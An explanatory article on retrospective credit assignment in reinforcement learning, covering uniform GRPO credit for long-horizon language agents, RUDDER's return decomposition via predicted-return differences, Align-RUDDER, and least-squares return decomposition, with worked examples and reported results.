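# Redistributing a final outcome to earlier actions: return decomposition and retrospective credit assignment

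## The problem of crediting many steps for one outcome

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of many actions caused a result. Marvin Minsky posed it for learning machines in 1961, writing that any success they achieve rests on "a vast number of internal decisions". *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) collects six later restatements of the problem and finds that researchers share a rough idea of credit but have no settled mathematical definition of it.

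The problem arises mainly in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a program acts, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Developers now use it to train language models as agents, which search the web, run commands or edit files for dozens of steps before an automatic check scores the finished job. Retrospective credit assignment divides that one score among the steps after the attempt ends, so that training can make the helpful steps more likely and the harmful ones less likely.

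### One agent, one score

Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, give a clean formal picture of such an agent. It starts from a task prompt $o_0$ and produces a response $a_0$, perhaps a search query. The environment replies with an observation $o_1$, the agent responds again, and so on until a last response $a_T$. The full record is the trajectory, or episode:

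$$\tau = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_T, a_T)$$

A step, or turn, is one response from the agent together with the reply it gets. The agent receives a single reward $R(\tau)$ at the end of the episode and none before, so this reward is also the episode's return. For example, when Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, the return was 1 if the agent's patch passed the tests and 0 if it failed.

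The agent's policy, written $\pi_\theta$, is the set of probabilities with which the model chooses each possible response, given the history $h_t$ up to that point; $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Three expected returns describe how matters stand in mid-episode:

$$V(h_t) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid h_t], \qquad Q(h_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid h_t, a_t], \qquad A(h_t, a_t) = Q(h_t, a_t) - V(h_t)$$

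The value $V$ is the expected return if the agent follows its current policy. When the return is either 0 or 1, $V$ is the probability of success. $Q$ is the expected return if the agent takes a particular action and then follows the policy. The advantage $A = Q - V$ is how much better that action is than what the policy does on average in the same situation.

Training nudges the weights along the policy gradient:

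$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\right]$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the direction in which to move the weights to make action $a_t$ more likely. The number $\Psi_t$ sets how far to move and whether to go forwards or backwards, so this is where credit enters the update. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) lists several choices of $\Psi_t$ that give the same gradient on average, including the whole return, the return minus a baseline, $Q$, and the advantage. A baseline is any number that does not depend on the action being judged. Subtracting one leaves the average gradient unchanged because the probabilities of the available actions always sum to one, so an equal bonus for every action cancels out.

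The choices differ in variance, and the advantage gives almost the lowest possible. The true advantage is unknown, so every practical method has to estimate it.

### Uniform credit

The older way to estimate it is to train a second network, the critic, to predict the value at every point. In work on language models the critic is usually about as large as the model itself, which makes it expensive, and it has to learn accurate predictions for every token from a reward that comes only at the last one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a method that does without it, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO. The model makes a group of $G$ attempts at the same task, and attempt $i$ receives

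$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Every token of that attempt gets this same number. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a training system, specifies that an agent's attempt is the entire episode, including all the model's messages and tool calls across all turns. The group average is the baseline. Dividing by the standard deviation only rescales the credits within a group, so the examples below omit it.

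GRPO provides no learning signal when every attempt in a group scores the same, because all the credits are zero. *FlashNext-RL* (Yao and He, 2026) discarded such groups while training a software agent, and had to collect an average of 1,393 attempts per update to obtain the roughly 1,026 used for training.

A small example shows what uniform credit does inside an episode. A shopping agent has to buy a particular product, and under its own policy it has a 0.4 chance of success at the start. A good search raises the chance to 0.6, and opening a wrong product lowers it to 0.3. Going back and opening the right product, in a single step, raises it to 0.9, and buying the product raises it to 1.0. The episode succeeds, so the return is 1. Four in ten attempts at this task succeed, so the group average is 0.4 and GRPO gives every step a credit of 1 − 0.4 = +0.6.

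| Step | Chance of success before | Chance after | Change | Uniform credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches well | 0.4 | 0.6 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Opens a wrong product | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.3 | +0.6 |
| Goes back, opens the right one | 0.3 | 0.9 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Buys | 0.9 | 1.0 | +0.1 | +0.6 |

If the shop's pages respond the same way every time, the change in the chance of success after a step equals that step's advantage. The wrong click lowered the agent's chance of success by 0.3, yet the update reinforces it as much as the recovery that saved the episode.

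The error averages out over many episodes. Of the attempts that reach this wrong click, three in ten succeed and give it +0.6, while seven in ten fail and give it −0.4, for an average of −0.1. The true advantage is −0.3. The two differ because uniform credit adds an average bonus of 0.2 to whatever the agent does after that search. Since every possible action at that point gets the same bonus, it cancels out. GRPO therefore discourages the wrong click in the long run, but it needs enough episodes to average over credits that differ by a full point depending on what happened at other steps.

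### Why long episodes make it worse

In a longer episode, more of the other steps contribute to the return used to judge each action. Schulman and colleagues describe this as confounding, since the return mixes an action's effect with the effects of everything before and after it, and they note that the variance of the gradient estimate grows with the length of the episode. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) likewise warns that giving every token in an answer the same number can increase the variance.

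When the return is 0 or 1, the expected squared changes in value along an episode add up to the variance of the return, which is at most 0.25. The signal from a typical step therefore gets weaker as episodes get longer. The root mean square change per step is at most 0.25 for an episode of four steps, 0.07 for fifty steps and 0.03 for three hundred. Under uniform credit, however, each step's credit still differs by a full point between success and failure, regardless of the episode's length.

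The steps in an episode need not deserve equal credit for its outcome, and in practice they seem not to. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes agent episodes as mostly routine actions with a few decisive choices, such as which tool or debugging strategy to use. Uniform credit assignment gives these choices the same credit as routine actions such as formatting. How much this weakens the learning signal is harder to say. The survey at one point puts the signal per action at 100 turns about a hundredfold below that of a single-turn task, but it later takes the safer position of rejecting any universal multiplier, because the variance also depends on the baseline and on how the actions vary together.

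GRPO was developed on short episodes. *DeepSeekMath* trained on single answers to mathematics questions, capped at 1,024 tokens. By contrast, Zhang reports that agents take 5 to 20 turns on WebShop, a simulated online store much like the one in the example, and from 20 to more than 100 on SWE-bench tasks, where they repair real software.

By the autumn of 2026, agent episodes were commonly tens of thousands of tokens long. In Yao and He's run, the median attempt had 29,000 tokens and 1% of attempts exceeded 108,000. Trajectories collected to teach agents by example can be longer. Those in *Interlock* (2026) average 28 turns and 84,000 tokens, and the coding trajectories in *TrajLong* (2026) average 52 tool calls and 83,000 tokens.

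Developers are also raising the limits on how many tool turns an agent can take. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents, raised its limit from 25 to 75 turns during one run, and *Li²SAO* (2026) allows a coding agent 300. Training on the final outcome alone may also lengthen episodes. *SWE-MILE* (2026) compares four reward schemes for software agents. Episodes grew longer under all four, mainly because the training retried hard tasks more often, but they grew most when the final outcome was the only reward.

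A finding by Ren and colleagues suggests that the step is a sensible unit to credit. Across 2,048 episodes of a search agent, a median of 89.5% of the variation in a critic's value predictions within an episode lay between turns, and the rest lay inside them. These predictions come from one critic in one training run and are not measured chances of success, but they fit the intuition that an agent's prospects change when the environment responds.

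### Three demands on credit

People who try to improve on uniform credit have one or more of three goals. The first is for the credits to add up to the outcome, so that nothing is lost or counted twice. The second is for each credit to be faithful, meaning that it matches what would have happened had the agent done something else at that step. The third is for the agent to learn faster. These goals are easy to confuse, but the shopping episode shows that meeting one does not guarantee meeting the others.

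The easiest requirement to satisfy is that the redistributed rewards add up to the original total. Giving each of the four steps 0.25 satisfies it, as does giving the purchase 1 and the other steps 0. The equal split rewards the wrong click, so it is not faithful. Putting the whole reward on the purchase reproduces the original reward, so it cannot speed up learning. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) proved that any redistribution that preserves each episode's total leaves the best policies unchanged. The theorem does not cover how long those policies take to learn, which in their analysis depends heavily on the redistribution.

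Faithful credit need not sum to the return. Suppose we measure each step's effect by deleting that step and keeping the rest. The episode fails without the search, the right product page or the purchase, so each of those steps has an effect of 1. Deleting the wrong click changes nothing, so its effect is 0. The effects sum to 3, although the return is only 1.

The measured effect of a step depends on the action it is compared with. The wrong click lowered the chance of success by 0.3 compared with the policy's average action, but by 0.6 compared with opening the right product at once, if that would have given a 0.9 chance. Zhang therefore insists that anyone making a causal claim about a step specify both the alternative action and how the episode continues afterwards.

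Faithfulness doesn't ensure fast learning either, because faithful credit takes extra computation to estimate. Scoring a single 50-step episode by continuing it eight times from each step takes 400 partial runs, about as much computing as 200 fresh episodes. Pignatelli and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which causal measures of an action's influence are reliable guides to improvement but hard to learn from experience, while ordinary action values are easier to learn but more likely to fail when the environment changes.

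Credit can also help learning while failing both other tests. One example is the return minus the value just before each step, a standard way to reduce noise with a critic. It gives the four shopping steps +0.6, +0.4, +0.7 and +0.1. These sum to 1.8, which has no particular meaning, and the wrong click gets much more credit than the purchase. Yet over many episodes the wrong click's credit averages −0.3, exactly its advantage, usually with less noise than the raw return. Training can work with credit that is wrong in each episode as long as it is right on average, which is a large part of the case for keeping uniform credit.

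The demands can be met together. The changes in the table (+0.2, −0.3, +0.6, +0.1) are faithful when each action is compared with the policy's average action, and they add up to 0.6, the return minus the starting chance. Both hold here because the shop is predictable. If the right product were sometimes out of stock at random, some of the change in the agent's chances would come from luck, and credit for the agent's choices alone would no longer account for the whole outcome.

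### Rival answers

Researchers have no agreed definition of credit. Arjona-Medina and colleagues define it as the change in predicted return from one step to the next. Other methods fit a reward to every step so that the rewards add up as closely as possible to the returns of many episodes, and treat those rewards as credit. Progress estimators for language agents measure how far a step moved the agent towards finishing the task. Some methods read credit from a model's attention weights or other internal signals, assuming that these mark the steps that mattered. Methods based on game theory use the Shapley value, which is a step's average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the steps could have been added. Hindsight methods base credit on how much more or less probable an action becomes once the result is known. Other methods use the verdict of a language model that has read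 the finished trajectory, usually with its outcome. Agents that write reflections on their failures keep a sentence of advice for the next attempt instead of a numerical score.

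## Credit as a change in predicted return: RUDDER

In RUDDER, short for "return decomposition for delayed rewards", a step's credit is the change in expected return at that step. José Arjona-Medina, Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues at Johannes Kepler University Linz released the method in 2018 and presented it at NeurIPS in 2019. They tested it on grid worlds and Atari games, but the definition applies to any episode with a single score at the end.

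### Why a late reward slows learning

Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that a delayed reward causes problems for both standard ways of learning an action's value from experience. The first, temporal-difference learning, moves each estimate a little towards the estimate for the next step. If the only reward comes at the end, the first episode changes only the estimate for the last step, and each later episode can carry the change one step further back. Each step back passes on only a fraction of the correction, equal to the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1 and estimates that start at zero, the first correction to reach an action ten steps before the end is a hundred-billionth of the reward. The early estimates therefore stay biased towards their starting values for a very long time. Eligibility traces, a common remedy, send the correction back within a single episode but shrink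 it at every step. At a typical setting of 0.9, about 0.5% of it remains after fifty steps.

Monte Carlo learning, which includes GRPO's uniform credit, instead averages the returns of whole episodes. This avoids the bias but has the noise described earlier. A random event late in an episode adds variance to the estimate for every earlier action that could lead to it, and the number of such actions at first grows exponentially with the delay.

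RUDDER changes the rewards so that there is no future reward left to estimate. Under any set of rewards, an action's value is its expected immediate reward plus the expected sum of all later rewards, written $\kappa$:

$$Q^{\text{new}}(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}[r_t \mid s_t,a_t] + \kappa_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the redistributed reward for step $t$ and $s_t$ is the state, which for a language agent is the history $h_t$. If $\kappa_t$ is zero at every step, an action's value is its average immediate reward. The paper's example is a watch repairer who wants to know whether a certain brand is worth repairing. The repairer knows the sale price but not the repair and delivery costs. Once the repairer knows the average delivery cost and adds it to the repair bill, no later cost remains to be estimated, and the repairer can decide by averaging past repair bills. ml-jku's *Blog post to RUDDER*, the Linz group's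 informal account, describes a ledger of expected reward in which any change in the balance is immediately given out as reward, so the balance always returns to zero.

### Three theorems

The first theorem, mentioned earlier, is that redistribution leaves the best policies unchanged. It rests on what Arjona-Medina and colleagues call return equivalence. Two decision processes are return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and give every policy the same expected return. They therefore have the same best policies, since a best policy is one with the highest expected return. Moving reward around within an episode doesn't change the episode's total, so it doesn't change any policy's expected return.

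The next theorem identifies the best division. A redistribution is optimal, in the paper's sense, if $\kappa_t$ is zero throughout. This happens exactly when the expected reward at each step is the difference between two consecutive action values of the original problem:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_t \mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1},s_t,a_t] = Q(s_t,a_t) - Q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$$

Just after action $a_t$, the expected total reward for the episode is $Q(s_t,a_t)$, because the original problem gives reward only at the end. The new rewards have the same expected total, which equals the reward already received plus $\kappa_t$, the expected sum of the rewards still to come. If $\kappa_t$ is zero at every step, the rewards received so far must add up to $Q(s_t,a_t)$. One step earlier they added up to $Q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$, so the latest reward is the difference between the two. Conversely, suppose every new reward is such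 a difference. Since the original problem gives no reward mid-episode, the expected next action value equals the current one. Each future difference therefore has an expected value of zero, and so does their sum, $\kappa_t$.

In a standard Markov decision process, the reward may depend only on the current state and action, but this difference in predicted return also depends on the previous state-action pair. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that, in general, no redistribution can both keep rewards Markov and make expected future rewards zero. They therefore use a wider class, the sequence-Markov decision process, in which rewards need not be Markov but transitions still must be.

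The third theorem shows that the new rewards are still good for choosing actions. Under an optimal redistribution,

$$Q^{\text{new}}(s_t,a_t) = Q(s_t,a_t) - \psi(s_t)$$

where $\psi(s_t)$ is the average value of the previous action, taken over the episodes that arrive at $s_t$. It doesn't depend on what the agent does next, so every available action loses the same amount and the advantages stay exactly as they were. For a language agent, whose history records its previous action, $\psi$ is simply the previous action's value. The offset works like the baseline in an ordinary policy gradient.

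Both later theorems concern one fixed policy. As the agent improves, its action values change, and the redistribution that was optimal for its earlier policy is no longer optimal. RUDDER therefore has to keep relearning the redistribution during training.

### The shopping episode under RUDDER

Write $Q_t$ for the value of the action at step $t$. The optimal rewards for an episode form a telescoping sum, in which each value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

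$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} (Q_t - Q_{t-1}) = Q_T - Q_{-1} = Q_T$$

The last equality holds because RUDDER sets the value before the first action, $Q_{-1}$, to zero. In the shopping episode, the final purchase determines the outcome, so $Q_T$ is 1 and the rewards sum to the return.

| Step | Previous value | New value | Redistributed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches well | 0 | 0.6 | +0.6 |
| Opens a wrong product | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
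| Goes back, opens the right one | 0.3 | 0.9 | +0.6 |
| Buys | 0.9 | 1.0 | +0.1 |

These are the changes in the chance of success from the earlier table, except that the search gets +0.6 instead of +0.2. The extra 0.4 is the agent's chance of success at the start, which is credited to the search because the count begins at zero. Any other opening action would have received the same 0.4, so it doesn't affect which opening action the agent learns to prefer, but it adds noise to the policy gradient unless a baseline removes it.

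The difference from uniform credit is easier to see when the episode fails. Suppose the agent searches well but then opens the wrong product and buys it. The rewards are +0.6, −0.3 and −0.3, which add up to the return of 0. Uniform credit gives all three steps −0.4, which penalizes the good search for the agent's later mistakes.

Chance events make the credits harder to interpret. Suppose opening the right product leads to success 90% of the time on average, but this time the page shows that it is out of stock, and the chance of success drops to 0.2. RUDDER's formula credits each action with the change in value since the previous action, so the agent's next action receives −0.7 on top of its own advantage. Every alternative at that point would have received the same −0.7, so the differences in credit between them are unaffected. RUDDER's optimal credit is therefore accurate on average and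 relative to other actions in the same situation, but it can misstate what an individual action did.

### Predicting the return with a recurrent network

All of this assumes that the action values are known. In practice they have to be learned, and RUDDER learns them by regression. It trains a network $g$ to predict the return from the sequence of states and actions, then pays each step the change in the prediction:

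$$r_t = g_t - g_{t-1}$$

Here $g_t$ is the prediction after step $t$, and $g_{-1}$ is zero. Arjona-Medina and colleagues use an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a memory forward. They chose it because they expect values in complex tasks to stay flat between sudden jumps. In the blog's example, an agent has to take a key, open a door and reach a treasure. Its chance of success jumps when it takes the key and again when it opens the door, but stays flat in between, possibly for thousands of steps. An LSTM can store "has the key" once and keep its prediction constant until something else happens. An ordinary feed-forward network has to compute the expected return anew from each state, and every small fluctuation in its predictions becomes a false reward. The LSTM's consecutive predictions also tend to share errors, which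 cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the other.

During training, the agent explores partly at random but avoids actions that its policy makes very unlikely, so that episodes last long enough to reach a delayed reward. A small buffer keeps the most instructive episodes. In the Atari experiments, it held up to 128 samples and favoured those with large prediction errors or unusual returns. The LSTM trains on this buffer, with more weight on its last prediction than on earlier ones. An ordinary reinforcement learning method then learns from the redistributed rewards, either by averaging them or through Q-learning or policy gradient.

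Because the predictor makes mistakes, RUDDER adds a correction after the last step:

$$r_{T+1} = R - g_T$$

Suppose that in the successful shopping episode the network predicts 0.5, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8 instead of the true values. The steps receive +0.5, −0.1, +0.3 and +0.1, which add up to 0.8, and the correction adds the missing 0.2. If an untrained network always predicts zero, the correction contains the entire return, which reproduces the original problem. The correction also includes any luck in the final outcome, so a large one doesn't necessarily mean the predictor is bad. Early in training, there is no way to tell whether bad predictions or luck caused it. In some experiments, RUDDER spreads the correction evenly over all the steps, which mixes in some uniform credit.

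As another safeguard, the Atari version computes one advantage from the game's own rewards and another from the redistributed rewards, then mixes them according to how accurate the final prediction is. The second advantage gets no weight once the prediction error reaches a fifth of its maximum possible value.

This network looks a lot like a critic, and the RUDDER paper accepts that the LSTM's output at each step is a value function of the events so far. But the paper argues that changes in this output become useful long before the output itself is accurate. Near the end of an episode the outcome is almost settled, so the network gets a clear training signal there. To predict well at the end, it has to store the key event when it happens, and its prediction jumps at that moment even if it is still badly wrong. The paper reports that the project began four years earlier with an LSTM used as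 an ordinary value function, which failed. It also reports that RUDDER succeeded on one toy task while the LSTM was still too inaccurate to serve as a value function.

### Why differences, and the problem of explaining away

The paper considers two other methods for dividing a return among the inputs used to predict it. Integrated gradients adds up the network's sensitivity to an input as that input goes from a blank reference to its actual content. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the prediction back through the network and splits it among the inputs layer by layer. Both compute a step's share using information from later in the episode, so the same action in the same situation can receive different amounts depending on what followed, which adds variance. A difference of predictions uses only what had happened by that step. The paper also rejects plain gradients, because they measure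 the effect of a slight change to an action, which can be small even if the action itself contributed a lot.

Using differences in predicted return to assign credit has its own weakness, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues call explaining away. In a standard decision process, the last state contains everything needed to predict the reward. If the shopping agent's final page reads "order confirmed" and names the right product, a network can predict the return perfectly from that page and ignore the search that led there. Its prediction then jumps only at the end, so the purchase gets all the credit and the redistribution is useless.

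RUDDER addresses this by feeding the network the changes between consecutive steps instead of full states. In the key example, the agent's state contains a key marker at every step after the pickup, but the marker changes only at the pickup. The network has to detect and store that change, so the pickup receives credit. This argument assumes that the changes are statistically independent, so that no later change reveals an earlier one. Real environments rarely satisfy this assumption. The Atari experiments used the difference between two frames together with the current frame, which partly reintroduces the problem, and the paper attributes RUDDER's poor result in the basketball game Double Dunk to explaining away. RUDDER also adds training terms that push the network to predict the return as early as it can.

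### Three toy tasks and 52 Atari games

Arjona-Medina and colleagues designed each of their three main toy tasks to expose a weakness in a rival method. In the first, an agent can run away from a time bomb and collect small rewards immediately, or try to defuse it, which half the time earns a large reward at the end. Defusing is better on average, but the agent needs accurate value estimates to discover this. RUDDER learned to defuse the bomb faster than temporal-difference learning, Monte Carlo learning and Monte Carlo tree search at every delay they tried.

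The second task, The Choice, is the most directly relevant to uniform credit. Only the first action matters. The agent then moves at random through states that add to or subtract from a final score. These random changes average out to zero, which leaves a bonus for the right first action. The table shows the average number of episodes each method needed over 100 trials.

| Delay in steps | RUDDER | Monte Carlo | Q-learning with traces |
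|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 |
| 20 | 3,814 | 22,911 | 171,572 |
| 30 | 3,667 | 41,922 | 305,894 |

RUDDER's learning time barely changes as the delay grows, while Monte Carlo goes from three times slower than RUDDER to eleven times slower. The LSTM can recognise random gains and losses as they occur, which keeps them from being credited to the first action. The paper's description of RUDDER as exponentially faster than Q-learning as the delay grows overstates these results. Exponential growth would multiply Q-learning's time by the same factor for every ten extra steps, but the factor falls from 2.6 to 1.8.

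In the third task, Trace-Back, the agent must accept an immediate loss of 50 on its second move to gain 150 at the end, and nothing it does afterwards matters. At a delay of 20 steps, two versions of RUDDER needed 1,049 and 1,159 episodes, compared with 186,874 for Q-learning with traces. The authors left Monte Carlo out of this comparison and say it would solve the task very quickly. That makes sense, since the later moves add no noise to the return. So RUDDER's gain over learning from whole-episode returns depends on how much irrelevant variation there is for the predictor to remove, and a long delay alone doesn't guarantee a gain.

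The Atari experiments compared PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a widely used policy-gradient method, with and without RUDDER on 52 games, training for 200 million frames per game with three random seeds. RUDDER had the higher average score during training, the paper's measure of learning speed, on 32 games, and PPO alone did on 20. At the end of training, RUDDER scored higher on 29 games and PPO on 23. These results are weak evidence of a general benefit. If each game were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 29 to 23 would occur about half the time, and one at least as uneven as 32 to 20 about one time in eight.

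The evidence for RUDDER is stronger in games with long delays. The authors picked out four games in which high scores depend mainly on learning from a delayed reward, and RUDDER raised the final score in all four. In Solaris, the score rose from 616 to 1,827. The other three are listed below with four of the games where RUDDER did worse, along with the authors' explanations.

| Game | PPO | PPO with RUDDER | What happened |
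|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 56 | 192 | Credit went to moves that steer the ball |
| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 | Credit went to surfacing for oxygen |
| Venture | 820 | 1,350 | Credit went to approaching the treasure |
| Breakout | 430 | 352 | The LSTM learned slowly |
| Hero | 32,383 | 15,068 | The predictor produced false rewards |
| Qbert | 28,763 | 16,631 | The predictor overfitted to early levels |
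| Double Dunk | −0.3 | −5.1 | Later states explained away the cause |

Most of the failures come from the predictor, an LSTM. "RUDDER: Return Decomposition for Delayed Rewards" warns that the method may not help when rewards are prompt, because training the LSTM takes extra time. It also warns that the LSTM struggles with very long sequences and that redistribution can introduce misleading rewards. To save computing time, the LSTM was trained on chunks of about 500 frames, and PPO's critic was used to estimate the reward beyond the end of an unfinished chunk.

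The NeurIPS reviewers of Arjona-Medina and colleagues raised some of the same points. One saw a trade-off between faster learning and errors in the contribution analysis, and asked for a closer look at the many Atari games where scores fell. Another called the work outstanding but worried that the engineering needed for Atari would discourage others, and noted that learning from whole sequences requires collecting full episodes first. Language agents already collect full episodes, since they are scored only when the episode ends.

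### How it differs from reward shaping

Researchers had long known a safe way to add intermediate rewards. Potential-based reward shaping assigns each state a number $\Phi$, its potential, and pays the agent for increases. Without discounting, the extra reward for a move from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ is

$$F_t = \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

These extra rewards also telescope, adding up over a whole episode to the final potential minus the initial one. The route between the initial and final states doesn't change this total, so the best policies stay the same.

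According to Arjona-Medina and colleagues, shaping adds to the original reward but leaves it at the end of the episode, so a temporal-difference learner still has a delayed reward to pass back. RUDDER instead moves the original reward to earlier steps. In the Trace-Back task, they built potentials for several shaping methods from RUDDER's own redistribution. At a delay of 20, the best of these methods still needed 35,852 episodes, more than thirty times as many as RUDDER.

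Shaping and redistribution are less distinct than this suggests, because shaping is a special case of redistribution, as the paper's appendix shows. Shaping gives the same rewards as RUDDER if the potential is the LSTM's prediction, can depend on actions as well as states, and is zero before the episode starts and after it ends. The last shaping term then subtracts the final prediction, $g_T$, from the return, leaving $R - g_T$, which is RUDDER's correction. Every other step receives $g_t - g_{t-1}$. The Trace-Back result is therefore evidence against the shaping methods as the paper set them up, but not against this version of shaping.

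Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), Schulman and colleagues' method for turning a critic's predictions into advantages, can be read as a form of reward shaping. One NeurIPS reviewer held back a recommendation to accept the RUDDER paper because the submission had no GAE baseline. The revised paper's PPO baseline uses GAE. At one extreme setting, GAE credits a step with the immediate reward plus the change in the critic's value, which is almost what RUDDER does. In practice, RUDDER differs by obtaining its predictions through regression on finished episodes, using a network that remembers events.

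### Learning from a few demonstrations

An LSTM needs many episodes, including some successful ones, to learn which events matter, but an untrained agent may never succeed on a very hard task. *Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2020) replaces the LSTM with sequence alignment, a technique from biology that works with a handful of successful demonstrations. It aligns the demonstrations to find the events they share, much as biologists align protein sequences from different species to find the parts that evolution has preserved.

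Align-RUDDER first turns each demonstration into a string of events by clustering the changes between consecutive states. Gaining a log, for example, is one event. It then aligns the strings with ClustalW, a standard program for aligning biological sequences. Matching events score the inverse of their frequency, so a match on an event that makes up 5% of the demonstrations scores 20, while a match on one that makes up half scores 2. Mismatches usually score slightly below zero. The alignment produces a profile of how well each event fits at each position. When the agent produces a new episode, Align-RUDDER aligns the part so far with the profile and gives each step a reward proportional to the rise in the alignment score. A correction at the end again makes the rewards add up to the return.

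Align-RUDDER compares alignment with an LSTM, each trained on 2, 5 or 10 episodes, in a simple test with a key and a chest. The test measures how often an important step receives more than the average reward for its episode. The rate was 0.96 for alignment and 0.46 for the LSTM. On two larger grid worlds with four and eight rooms, Align-RUDDER also learned significantly faster than the original RUDDER and several imitation methods when it had ten demonstrations or fewer.

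The hardest test was obtaining a diamond in the video game Minecraft, which requires a long sequence of gathering materials and making tools. The agent received a reward only for the diamond. Patil and colleagues aligned the ten shortest successful human demonstrations, using 19 kinds of event based on changes in the player's inventory, and treated the steps with high redistributed reward as sub-goals. They then trained a separate agent for each stretch between sub-goals. The system found a diamond in 0.1% of attempts. For comparison, if the agents succeeded at each of the 31 consecutive sub-tasks half the time, the system would find a diamond about once in two billion attempts. The result depends on more than redistribution, which supplied the sub-goals. Imitation and PPO taught the individual skills, and within each sub-task the reward still came only at the end.

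The credit also has a narrower meaning here, because it measures how closely an episode follows the strategy in the demonstrations. It reflects expected return only to the extent that success depends on following that strategy. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that alignment may fail if the demonstrations use different strategies, or if there are many more than about twenty kinds of event. The reward then stays at the end of the episode, and redistribution brings no benefit. The same would happen to an agent that found a good solution no demonstrator had used. This would be a serious limitation for a coding agent, which can repair the same bug in many ways.

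Arjona-Medina and colleagues showed that RUDDER's learning converges under standard assumptions, but thought it hard to prove that it converges to an optimal policy, since it might get stuck at a worse one. Patil and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Holzleitner and others that proves convergence for RUDDER's learning methods under commonly used assumptions. They also extend the optimality result to rewards that depend on more than the last two steps, as alignment scores generally do, and note that modern Hopfield networks, a type of associative memory, can replace the LSTM. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several methods that drop the sequence model and instead fit a reward to each step directly, so that the rewards add up to the return.

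## Credit as per-step rewards fitted to add up to the return

Methods that drop RUDDER's sequence model treat the return as a sum of hidden step rewards and estimate those rewards by regression over many episodes. A step gets a high reward if episodes containing it have higher returns than similar episodes without it, so these methods need no theory of what makes a step important.

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, write the objective as a least-squares problem:

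$$\mathcal{L}_{RD}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\Big(R(\tau) - \sum_{t} \hat{r}_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big)^2\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a store of past episodes and $\hat{r}_\theta$ is a network that outputs a reward for one step. The agent trains on these rewards, as in RUDDER, and the network keeps training as new episodes arrive.

The objective assumes that the return is close to a sum of rewards, each depending only on the current state and action. Ren, Guo and colleagues give the distance a robot runs and the number of products a factory makes as examples. Unlike RUDDER's credit, which is the change in predicted return, a fitted reward is the step's own contribution to the return. The agent still has to learn which early steps lead to later steps with high rewards.

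### What comparing episodes can reveal

Suppose the shopping agent now buys two items per episode and receives one score for the whole basket.

| Episode | Basket | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tea and bread | 5 |
| 2 | Tea and soap | 2 |
| 3 | Bread and soap | 3 |

The first two baskets differ only in one item, so bread must be worth 3 more than soap. Tea, bread and soap could still be worth 2, 3 and 0, or 1, 4 and 1, for example. The third basket leaves only 2, 3 and 0. The regression has found the reward for each purchase, although the agent never received a score for an individual item.

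Now suppose the agent always buys tea and bread together. Every basket shows that the pair is worth 5, but a split of 2 and 3 fits as well as 5 and 0, or 100 and −95. More episodes of the same kind can't determine the right split. If the shop sells the two only as a set, a wrong split does no harm, because no policy can obtain one without the other. If buying both is just the agent's habit, the agent can learn from a wrong split to stop buying bread. Its new baskets would then reveal the error, but some of those episodes would go badly.

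Long episodes make such ambiguities common. A thousand-step episode provides one equation for up to a thousand unknown rewards, so Ren, Guo and colleagues call the problem ill-posed. *Latent Reward* (2024), by Qu, Jiang and colleagues, describes how this can mislead an agent that has to find a hidden button to open a door. A light switch is easier to reach, and early successes often include turning on the light, so the regression rewards turning it on and the agent may get stuck doing that.

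The fit is easier with few time steps and a simple model. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) divides a weekly reward among twelve decisions by fitting twelve predictions that add up to the weekly total. It first estimates how much of a person's step count the program's action explains, because the raw count also reflects how active the person usually is.

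### From even spreading to random subsets

The simplest way to handle the ambiguity is to refuse to choose. Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, spread each return evenly over its episode and then average what each state-action pair receives across episodes. Their method, Iterative Relative Credit Refinement or IRCR, uses the reward

$$r_g(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau) \mid (s,a) \in \tau\right]$$

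with returns rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. It needs no extra network.

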